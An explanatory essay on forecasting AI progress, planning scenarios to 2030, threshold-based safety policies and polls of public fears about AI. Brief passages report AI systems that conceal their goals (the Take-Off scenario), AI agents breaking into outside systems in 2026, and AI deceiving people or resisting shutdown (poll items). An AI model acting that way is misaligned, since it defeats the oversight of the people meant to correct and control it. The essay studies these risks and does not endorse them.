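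The forecasters were close on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure. They also overestimated public concern. A few predicted an average score on RE-Bench above 1.82, which is roughly the highest possible average according to Epoch AI. A score of 1 on that test matches a human expert.

Groups that expected slower AI progress have mostly underestimated it. In the summer and autumn of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who have a record of good forecasting, for a tournament on long-term risks. Superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and experts on the subject put it at 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI reached that level in July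 2025. One such surprise proves little, since an event with a 2.3 percent chance should happen about once in 43 cases, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests. Across 38 questions on many subjects, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall.

LEAP has a similar record so far. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The experts were wrong, but the small number of problems made their error look larger. There were only 15, so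 GPT-5.2 had solved five and the experts had expected about two. A reader also pointed out that the four best earlier models had already solved three different problems between them.

In April 2026, when METR's 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel predicted what it would be at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes short of the experts'.

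The median expert expected the 80 percent horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. If the 80 percent horizon doubled every seven months, as METR's original study found for the 50 percent horizon, it would grow from 1.5 to eight hours by September 2027. The experts were therefore forecasting a marked slowdown. A slowdown could still happen, but the jump in May made it less likely.

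Long-range forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier should do so at once, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the researchers reacted too slowly to new evidence. The Metaculus date for AGI also became much earlier after 2020, reaching around 2031 by early 2025, but by July 2026 it had moved back to October 2032. Forecasters therefore put AGI about six years away both times, despite more than a year of progress in between. They may have been too optimistic in early 2025, but no one will know until the question resolves.

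Accurate short-term forecasts don't show who is right about AGI or the upper limit. In Epoch AI's comparison, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree about how well those scores reflect AI's ability to do work in general. LEAP's past errors are a good reason to expect somewhat faster progress on tests than its median, but they aren't enough to work out how many years to subtract from a forecast of 2050.

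### What happens to extreme views

A median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI will never reach some level of capability at 1, 10, 20, 30 and 90 percent. The table shows four ways to combine their answers, and how each result changes if the person who answered 1 percent lowers her estimate to one in a million. The geometric mean uses *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't.

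| Method | Lowest answer 1% | Lowest answer one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Average of the probabilities | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 20% | 4% |
| The same, without the highest and lowest answers | 19% | 19% |

A forecast of 90 percent can noticeably shift the average, but the average barely changes when a forecaster goes from nearly certain to certain. The geometric mean changes more, which helps if the forecaster knows something and hurts if she is merely overconfident. Answers about very unlikely events can vary greatly with the format of the question, so it is safer to remove the extreme forecasts before combining the rest. But then a lone dissenter with a good argument for a limit on AI capability would have no influence.

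AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers, then averages the probabilities. The type of curve it used in 2023 always rises to 100 percent eventually, so it assigned a date, perhaps centuries away, even to researchers who believed AI would never reach human level. The method works well enough for finding the year when the odds reach 50 percent, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that AI will stop below human level.

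Combined figures also hide how much people disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of mathematics problems that carry a million-dollar reward. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the experts gave 81 percent or more, and another quarter 30 percent or less. A planner who saw only the median might prepare for a moderately likely event, although many experts considered it very likely or rather unlikely.

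## How do planners prepare without knowing the limit?

Governments have to make decisions that depend on how capable AI becomes, and many of these can't wait until forecasters agree. A student who enters a British medical school in 2026 will graduate in about 2031 and may still be practising in 2070.

Planners usually weigh each outcome by its probability. Suppose a retraining programme costs £2 billion and would prevent losses of £10 billion if AI replaced many office workers by 2030. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of that happening is above 20 percent. But if half the experts put the chance at 5 percent and the other half at 50, the calculation gives opposite answers.

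Deep uncertainty can be worse than in this example, where the experts at least agree on the list of outcomes. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, recommends scenarios for cases where even the range of possibilities is unknown and more data or calculation won't settle the matter. It gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, and neither does *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), the OECD paper with four scenarios for AI.

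Refusing to give probabilities doesn't remove the need for them. A government that declines to pay for the retraining programme is acting as if the chance were below 20 percent, even if nobody has stated a number. Scenarios help most when planners can find a measure that works in all of them, because then the probabilities hardly matter.

### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2025, extended existing trends and interviewed nine researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They describe AI capability with nine OECD ratings, each from 1 to 5, where 5 means roughly human level. The first column below gives the ratings for the best systems of late 2024. These ratings would stay the same through 2030 if progress stalls. The other columns give hypothetical ratings for 2030.

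| Ability | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

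Metacognition here means checking one's own reasoning and knowing what one doesn't know. The scale's tests stop at human level, so for a variant with superintelligence, Hobbs and colleagues could only write ">5" for most abilities.

Progress could stall because current methods reach their limits and nobody finds a replacement, or because investment collapses. It could slow as it did with antibiotics, which researchers discovered quickly from the 1940s to the 1960s and then less often once they had found the easy ones. It could continue as it did with computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades. Progress could also accelerate if AI contributed more and more to its own development. The historical comparison is DNA sequencing, which new methods made cheaper at an increasing rate between 2000 and 2020.

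Hobbs and colleagues also extended the trend in time horizons, starting from 137 minutes for software tasks at a 50 percent success rate. In their projections, the horizon by mid-2030 is four hours if progress stalls, two days if each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the last, and 24 days if it keeps doubling every seven months. These are 24-hour days, so 24 days is 576 hours of human work, or more than 14 forty-hour weeks.

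In the accelerating scenario, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If that continued, the horizon would become infinite in less than six years, but Hobbs and colleagues stop the extrapolation at a horizon of one month because they don't consider the measure useful beyond that. They call the 10 percent figure relatively arbitrary. At 30 percent, AI would reach the scenario's level of capability in 2027; at 3 percent, in 2034; and with no acceleration, in 2037. Two of the four scenarios could therefore reach the same level of capability at different times.

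Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to discount any of the four scenarios. A complete stall would require algorithms to stop improving, although the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. But nobody knew whether training models to reason would help much outside mathematics, coding and other fields where answers are easy to check. The researchers they interviewed mostly expected something between slower and continued progress, but all of them considered a wide range plausible. The inability to discount a scenario is still little guide to its likelihood, since one with a 2 percent chance can be as hard to discount as one with a 50 percent chance.

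### What 2026 has shown about the four scenarios

AI advanced beyond its 2025 level, at least on digital tasks. In February 2026, the month the OECD published the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, already three times the stall scenario's figure for 2030. But a plateau could begin later. Hobbs and colleagues mention the possibility that progress is rapid until 2027 and then stops.

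Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* reports on an OECD economic outlook that warns of a market crash if the large investments in AI don't pay off. Fewer than 10 percent of people use generative AI for work every day. The OECD estimates that a crash combined with high energy prices could lower global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027. Its chief economist said this was not a prediction for the next year.

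In the slowing scenario, AI reaches the level of a researcher in structured mathematical reasoning by 2030. AI systems were already making significant contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, so this part has come early. Other parts are still accurate, such as AI's dependence on people to define tasks and review important decisions.

If progress continues, AI should be able to complete month-long professional projects with high reliability by 2030. The failed research papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study show that in mid-2026 AI still had far to go when success depended on judgement. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence for acceleration, but Epoch AI's index, which covers all companies, rose only slightly faster than before.

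Time horizons can't yet show which scenario is closest: slowing, continuing or accelerating progress. Suppose all three start from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025, and the first doubling takes seven months in each. By June 2026 the horizon would be 9.0 hours if progress slowed, 9.6 if it continued and 9.9 if it accelerated. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that month ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270. All were above the three projections, but they were far too uncertain to distinguish between them.

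### Three trajectories from the UK

The British scenarios draw on newer evidence, including the 12-hour horizon, and cover much more than capability. They combine six *critical uncertainties*, factors that matter greatly and are hard to predict. These are AI's capability, who develops it and has access to it, its security, how widely people adopt it, how many workers it displaces, and how far countries cooperate. For capability there are three trajectories to 2030:

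| Trajectory | AI compared with people | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Progress continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in some fields | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Progress takes off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

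Two scenarios can assume the same path for AI capability and still have very different outcomes. AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but in the first it mostly helps workers and unemployment stays stable, while in the second it replaces many workers and unemployment rises to recession levels.

The Government Office for Science developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They began with five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. They then compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that were implausible or contradictory. Rejecting one pair of outcomes removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties can still combine in eight ways. This left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because they voted for variety, the number of scenarios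 that share a trajectory doesn't indicate how likely it is. For example, two of the five current scenarios have slower progress, but this doesn't mean that slower progress has a 40 percent chance of happening.

The 2026 update separated job displacement from adoption, raising the number of uncertainties to six, and rewrote all the scenarios. None of the new scenarios combines high capability with low adoption, though the Government Office for Science accepts that this could happen if legal, cultural or organisational barriers persist. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this when they compare AI with electricity, so a planner who finds their view convincing would need to add a sixth scenario.

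The British range also starts higher than the OECD's, with AI in 2030 substantially more capable than in 2026 even on the slowest trajectory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the wider range, from a plateau to acceleration, but it is not independent support for the OECD because it uses the OECD's four scenarios, as the law firm Trowers & Hamlins explains in its summary. Bengio, who chaired the report, was also one of the nine researchers Hobbs and colleagues interviewed, and Hobbs is among the experts who reviewed or advised on the British scenarios.

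Others plan with fewer scenarios. In April 2026 Bo Li, a deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, described two, one with gradual adoption of AI and one with rapid adoption. News Ghana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook* reports that he advised choosing policies with high *option value*, meaning those that leave a government free to change course later. For example, a three-year contract for an AI system has more option value than a ten-year one, and may be worth a higher price.

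### Testing one policy against all three

To stress-test a policy, planners ask how it would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what they would have to change. Suppose a health department is considering requiring a doctor to check every diagnosis an AI system makes. Each check takes five minutes, so 10,000 diagnoses would take doctors about 833 hours. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

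If progress slows, the AI might be wrong in 500 of the 10,000 cases. A doctor would then find an error about once every 100 minutes. That is often enough to keep the doctor alert and justify the time, so the rule works well.

On the middle trajectory, the AI might be wrong in 50 cases, and a doctor would spend nearly 17 hours checking to find one error. Doctors might begin to approve everything. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* calls this kind of behavior automation bias. Patients would also wait longer for treatment because of checks that rarely helped them.

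If AI takes off, it might make one error in 10,000 cases. Doctors who overruled it in 1 percent of cases would be wrong at least 99 out of every 100 times they did so. Dropping all human checks could also be dangerous, because the leading AI system in the Take-Off scenario conceals its goals, and a good record might not show how it would behave later.

The rule therefore fails on two of the three trajectories, though it is a sensible starting point. The department could keep it for now, record how often the AI and the doctors are each right, and pay an independent team to investigate a random sample of cases. Those records would be useful on every trajectory and would show when the rule needed to change.

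The real Department of Health and Social Care used the scenarios differently. It assumed AI would become highly capable and tested its plans only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the health service's main question is how to use and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. Those three scenarios probably put more strain on the system. But the department left out both scenarios in which progress slows, so it could not identify plans that would fail if AI never learned to do the work they depend on.

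### Is it safer to assume there is no limit?

The Asilomar principle of 2017 advised against strong assumptions about AI's upper limit. Conn took it a step further and wrote that, until there is evidence of what AI can achieve, it is safer to assume that there are no upper limits. With the reasons her interviewees gave, the precautionary argument runs roughly like this:

1. Experts don't agree on AI's upper limit.
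2. Planners should therefore avoid strong assumptions about it.
3. If they prepare for extremely capable AI and it never arrives, they lose little.
4. If they don't prepare and it does arrive, they could lose a great deal.
5. They should therefore plan as if AI had no upper limit.

Stefano Ermon of Stanford supported the second premise by arguing that people a hundred years ago would have found it very hard to imagine today's world, so he recommended caution about predictions. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville supplied the third premise. He wanted AI safety researchers to assume the worst case by default, as researchers in cryptography and complexity theory do. He said, "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape."

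The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises. Someone who avoids strong assumptions about the limit must also avoid assuming that there is none, which is a very strong assumption and, given the limits that physics sets, a false one. Even cryptographers assume that an attacker has limits. They usually suppose that the attacker knows how a code works but can't try all of its roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Most modern encryption would be useless against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

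The third premise is the weakest, because preparation costs money and attention. Suppose a government has three choices, and the table gives the total cost of each in billions of pounds, including any damage AI does:

| Preparation | AI stalls | AI continues to improve | AI takes off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Moderate | 10 | 15 | 120 |
| Maximum | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Under Yampolskiy's worst-case rule, the government compares the largest number in each row and chooses maximum preparation. Under another rule, *minimax regret*, it compares each choice with what would have been best in hindsight. Its largest possible regret with moderate preparation is £40 billion, the difference between 120 and 80 if AI takes off. With maximum preparation, its regret could be £60 billion if AI stalls, so it chooses moderate preparation. A government that weighted the outcomes by probability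 would choose maximum preparation if it put the chance of a take-off above about 55 percent, and no preparation if it was confident enough that AI would stall. For example, with an 80 percent chance of a stall and a 20 percent chance of continued improvement, no preparation would cost £8 billion on average and moderate preparation £11 billion.

The result depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome could be. If a take-off cost £2,000 billion with anything less than maximum preparation, maximum preparation would be the best choice under both rules, and a 4 percent chance of a take-off would be enough to justify it. The precautionary argument is therefore strong for someone who thinks that highly capable AI could be catastrophic and that preparation would help, but the lack of a known limit isn't a sufficient reason for maximum preparation if they doubt either.

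In the same interviews, Dan Weld objected because he feared that worry about superhuman AI would distract people from nearer problems, such as job losses and terrorists who reprogram an AI system to kill. His doubts about the timing are less convincing than they were in 2017, but officials still have limited time, and work on one danger takes some of it away from another. The conflict is smaller where one measure helps with both. Better defences against cyberattacks, for instance, would help protect against criminals today and a rogue AI later.

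Two other researchers accepted the principle because of what AI could do for people. Guruduth Banavar of IBM described intelligence as the ability to process information to predict the future and adapt to it. He thought machines might well be able to do that, and he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced they could become. His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to how much AI could improve human decisions if it worked alongside people. The principle can therefore support both Yampolskiy's precautions and Banavar's wish to keep developing AI.

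Which assumption is cautious also depends on the decision. A safety engineer is cautious if she assumes AI will be very capable. A hospital manager who assumes the same and stops training radiologists takes a risk, because patients will have no one to read their scans if AI stops improving.

### Acting when AI reaches a threshold

Planners can avoid guessing the limit by deciding in advance which precautions they will take if AI reaches a certain level. If it never does, they don't have to take them. Some AI companies have adopted this approach in voluntary safety frameworks.

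Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, included a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached that threshold. It applied stricter security and filters against requests for such help when it released the model, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

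A company can also rewrite its own rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and it relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. Its caution about pausing alone is understandable, since a competitor might continue, but a threshold does little if the company can cross it when competition intensifies. CADE notes that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn risk management into formal requirements.

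Thresholds also depend on good measurements. According to the same summary, pre-release tests don't always predict how a model will behave in the real world, and developers often keep important information to themselves. If a rule took effect at a time horizon of 100 hours, METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have been enough to tell whether the model had reached it.

Finally, safeguards take time to build. Suppose AI becomes dangerous at a horizon of 400 hours and the safeguards take 14 months. If the horizon doubles every seven months, work has to start when it reaches 100 hours, but if it doubles every three months, work has to start at about 16 hours. Planners who use thresholds don't need to know AI's upper limit, but they still need to forecast how fast AI will improve.

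## How far does the public think AI will go, and what worries it besides jobs?

A government that ties its precautions to a level of AI capability needs public support for them, and people may not give it if they doubt that AI will ever reach that level. Researchers have seldom asked the public how far AI will go. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that AGI was almost absent from those that collected data. The studies mostly asked about AI in general, or about one use such as healthcare or self-driving cars.

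### What people expect AI to become

One survey that did ask came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 US adults online for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defined *expert-level AI* for respondents as AI that pursues complex goals on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks, such as original research, medical diagnosis and corporate strategy. It defined *superhuman AI* as AI that significantly exceeds the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks.

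According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 49 percent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years, and 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five. One of the possible answers was that such AI already exists, so these figures may include people who thought it had arrived. Another question asked how each kind of AI would be developed, or whether something would prevent it:

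| Group | Expert-level AI: developed | Expert-level AI: prevented | Superhuman AI: developed | Superhuman AI: prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 75% | 15% | 67% | 23% |
| High score on an AI quiz | 86% | 8% | 77% | 15% |
| Low score on the quiz | 59% | 26% | 54% | 31% |
| Claimed advanced or expert knowledge | 71% | 25% | 59% | 36% |

The 23 percent who thought something would prevent superhuman AI include people who expected governments to stop it, so not all of them believed AI has an upper limit below that level. When the same survey asked for a date, very few answered "never". So few Americans seem to expect technical limits to keep AI below superhuman ability, though the exact share depends on the question.

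It's unclear whether knowing more about AI makes people expect more of it. High scorers on the AI quiz were the most likely to think superhuman AI would come, but people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more than twice as likely as high scorers to think something would prevent it. The quiz may also favour people who already think highly of AI's abilities. Anyone who believed AI could do almost anything would have correctly answered that it can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, though they would have lost points on other items, such as whether AI can feel genuine emotions or run a successful company.

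The institute released the poll alongside a public statement it had organised against superintelligence, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Bryson Gillette also told respondents that many AI researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. People who read this before they gave their dates may have chosen earlier ones. But few respondents thought superhuman AI would quickly follow expert-level AI, so they didn't simply accept the claim.

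Half of these respondents expected expert-level AI by about October 2027, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a median date of 2042 for machines that can do every task. Part of the difference comes from the definitions, since an AI system could match experts on "a wide range of tasks" and still fail at many others. The public also doesn't always expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's public sample expected time horizons to grow more slowly than its experts did.

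### How many people don't know?

In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 10 percent were unsure whether anyone would develop expert-level AI and 11 percent were unsure about superhuman AI. Among low scorers on the quiz, the shares were 14 and 15 percent. Elon University's July 2025 *Poll* of 1,005 US adults asked how AI would affect human abilities such as creativity and decision-making by 2035. The public was more likely than a group of experts to answer "don't know".

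Such figures depend on whether the pollster offers that answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives results from a survey of US adults in February 2026. In September, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked a similar question about the speed of AI's development, and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the answers:

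| Answer | Pew, February 2026 | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | Not reported |

AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent, so it probably didn't offer "not sure". The share who answered "too fast" is almost the same in both polls, but Pew's rises to 75 percent if we leave out its unsure respondents. People who know little about AI may pick "about right" when they have to choose an answer. Opinions could also have changed in the seven months between the polls.

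A poll that shows few undecided people doesn't prove that most have a settled view of how far AI will go. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who talked about the AP-NORC poll, said of AI, "I don't know where it's going to land." In a survey without a "not sure" option, he would still have to pick an answer.

### Worries people volunteer

For *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) recruited 330 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The sample matched the population in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning. Participants rated their fear and hope about AI from 0 to 10, then described both in their own words. They did this before seeing the views of any AI leaders, so those views couldn't have influenced their answers.

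The researchers sorted the answers into themes. These are some of the fears they counted:

| Fear | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 144 |
| Irresponsible use of AI | 66 |
| Misinformation | 55 |
| Uncontrollable AI | 49 |
| Decline in inventive thinking | 42 |
| AI gaining consciousness | 19 |

Job losses were the most common worry by a wide margin, but 231 of these 375 mentions were about something else. One participant expected companies to prefer AI to human workers because it needs no health insurance or time off, and others feared that unemployment would lead to poverty and unrest. Fears of misinformation were mostly about *deepfakes*, which are realistic fake videos and recordings. Participants described videos of public figures saying things they never said and AI that imitates the voices of people's relatives.

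The ranking below first place depends on how the researchers grouped the answers. The theme of irresponsible use includes crime, surveillance, exploitation by companies and governments, energy consumption and violations of intellectual property, each of which would have fewer mentions as a separate theme. Uncontrollable AI and AI gaining consciousness are both fears about what AI might become, and combining them would create a theme with 68 mentions, enough for second place.

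Counting mentions also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Among white participants, the most fearful stood out for mentioning control problems, such as AI becoming uncontrollable. Those with average scores named a broader range of fears, including military uses and the loss of their own creativity. So fewer people may worry about loss of control than about unemployment, but those who do may worry more. The groups are too small to confirm this.

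Moreira and colleagues compared the public's answers with published interviews with 100 influential people in AI, whom *Time* magazine chose in 2023. Lost or worse jobs were also the most common theme in the interviews, with 13 mentions, followed by loss of privacy with 12. Privacy was not one of the public's five main themes, although some participants mentioned surveillance. But Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), from the same February survey, found that a majority of US adults thought AI would put their personal information at risk. People can believe that AI threatens their privacy without thinking of it first when asked what they fear.

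### What happens when pollsters supply the list

The Future of Life Institute's poll used closed questions. Respondents rated whether each of several risks was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI:

| Risk of expert-level AI | Good reason not to develop it |
|---|---|
| AI systems pursue their goals in harmful ways | 64% |
| Massive concentration of wealth and power | 63% |
| AI systems coordinate and exclude humans | 63% |
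| Military surveillance and automated weapons | 61% |
| Mass unemployment | 61% |
| AI systems improve without human permission | 59% |

Here unemployment is level with automated weapons and slightly behind harmful goals, but the whole list spans only five percentage points, so the order means little. Sixty-six percent considered loss of control a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, and the same share said this of human extinction. Unemployment was not on that list, so we can't tell whether people would have rated it higher or lower.

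AP-NORC's poll gave a similar result without asking about hypothetical systems. Eight in ten US adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, and the same share wanted it to make protecting workers a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In the study by Moreira and colleagues, people mentioned jobs almost three times as often as uncontrollable AI.

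These results can all be true. Suppose 100 people are seriously worried about both unemployment and loss of control, and 75 of them consider unemployment worse. If a pollster asks what they fear most, 75 will name unemployment and 25 will name loss of control. If the pollster asks about each worry separately, all 100 will say they are seriously worried about both. Theusch, for example, named the loss of jobs, including his own, as his main concern, but he also mentioned the film *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity. An open question that allowed only one answer would record just his worry about jobs.

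Closed questions can also create opinions. Someone who has never thought about AI systems coordinating with one another can still call this a good reason for caution once a pollster brings it up. But open questions miss worries that people have but don't think of when asked, especially when answers are short. Moreira and colleagues limited answers to 350 characters, enough for two or three sentences.

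Chapman University has surveyed Americans about their fears 12 times, and it first asked specifically about AI in the most recent survey, of 1,221 adults in April 2026. Two of the new items entered the top ten, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report. Harm from AI to the political process ranked third, with 51.9 percent afraid or very afraid, and harm from AI to the economy ranked seventh, with 49.7 percent. Earlier surveys could not have ranked these fears, which people may have had for years.

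In a third format, people choose between worries. The September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked US adults whether they worried more about people who use AI to harm humanity or AI agents that do harm on their own. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52 percent, and autonomous agents for 33 percent. Yet in the same poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, so many of those who chose human misuse must also have been worried about survival.

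### Which worries depend on how capable AI becomes?

To sort the worries, we can ask which would remain if AI stopped improving today.

| Worry | If AI stopped improving today |
|---|---|
| Misinformation and deepfakes | Would remain |
| Loss of privacy | Would remain |
| Crime and surveillance with AI | Would remain |
| Decline in people's own thinking | Would remain if people kept relying on AI |
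| Concentration of wealth and power | Would partly remain |
| Loss of control over AI | Would become much smaller |
| AI that surpasses people and makes their decisions | Would mostly disappear |

AI can spread misinformation without becoming more capable than it is now. In a nationally representative poll in April 2025, 65 percent of Americans thought AI would increase the spread of false information, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, a Cobb County Courier article by the political scientists who ran the poll. Privacy violations don't require further progress either, since a company can misuse personal data with quite simple software.

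One fear is that people will think less for themselves. Elon University found the public considerably more negative than experts about AI's effect on curiosity, creativity and decision-making. Whether people think less depends more on their habits than on AI's upper limit. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay may not learn to write, even if the chatbot never improves. But better AI could make the problem worse by giving people fewer reasons to practise.

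The risk of losing control of AI depends much more on capability. An AI system that can't carry out a long plan can't do much damage by itself, whatever its goals. But AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, so some loss of control is now possible with existing AI. The fear of extinction still rests mostly on systems that nobody has built. Fear of conscious AI is harder to link to a level of capability, because a system could become far more capable without becoming conscious.

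People in the study by Moreira and colleagues volunteered irresponsible use and misinformation as worries a combined 121 times, compared with 49 for uncontrollable AI. Quinnipiac's forced-choice question gave a similar result, although more capable AI could also help criminals do more harm. Control and extinction came first in the lists in the Future of Life Institute's poll, but its questions were specifically about AI more capable than today's. This evidence suggests that people think more readily of fears that don't depend on further progress, but that most share the fears about highly capable AI when asked.

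Job loss also depends on how capable AI becomes. Theusch can lose his job to a self-driving truck only if the truck can drive his route. Someone may worry about both jobs and loss of control because of a single belief, that AI will become very capable. The percentage of people who report each worry doesn't show whether the two worries share that source.

### Did the summer's incidents change opinion?

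Polls about human survival seem to show alarm rising quickly. The table includes a YouGov poll cited by the Future of Life Institute and a September 2026 poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). All the respondents were American.

| Poll | Date | View | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | March 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
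| Cobb County Courier | April 2025 | Worry that AI will threaten humanity's future | 56% |
| Future of Life Institute | September and October 2025 | Extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% |
| The Express Tribune | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

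The first two polls are a month apart and differ by 19 points. Opinion probably didn't change that much in a month, so most of the difference must come from the wording, the answer options or the samples. AI could threaten humanity's future without ending the human race, for example, and more people will agree with the weaker claim. The rise between 2025 and 2026 could also come from such differences between polls.

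Closer comparisons show little change. In Pew's February poll, 63 percent of Americans thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 percent in AP-NORC's September poll. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Because that question is about daily life, the answers may not reflect concern about a break-in at a technology company.

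Support for human control was also high before the incidents. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. In September, eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. The two questions were different, but there is no sign that support jumped after the incidents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), also from September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow development without stopping it.

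Attitudes towards AI have soured. Rutgers University surveyed 5,154 US adults in July and August 2026 for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Half said they were worried about AI, and 30 percent said they were angry about it, up from 19 percent in late 2024. Worry was almost as common among daily users of AI, at 48 percent. Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. The change was largest among young adults, who had become more sceptical about AI's overall impact, its use by businesses and its effect on jobs.

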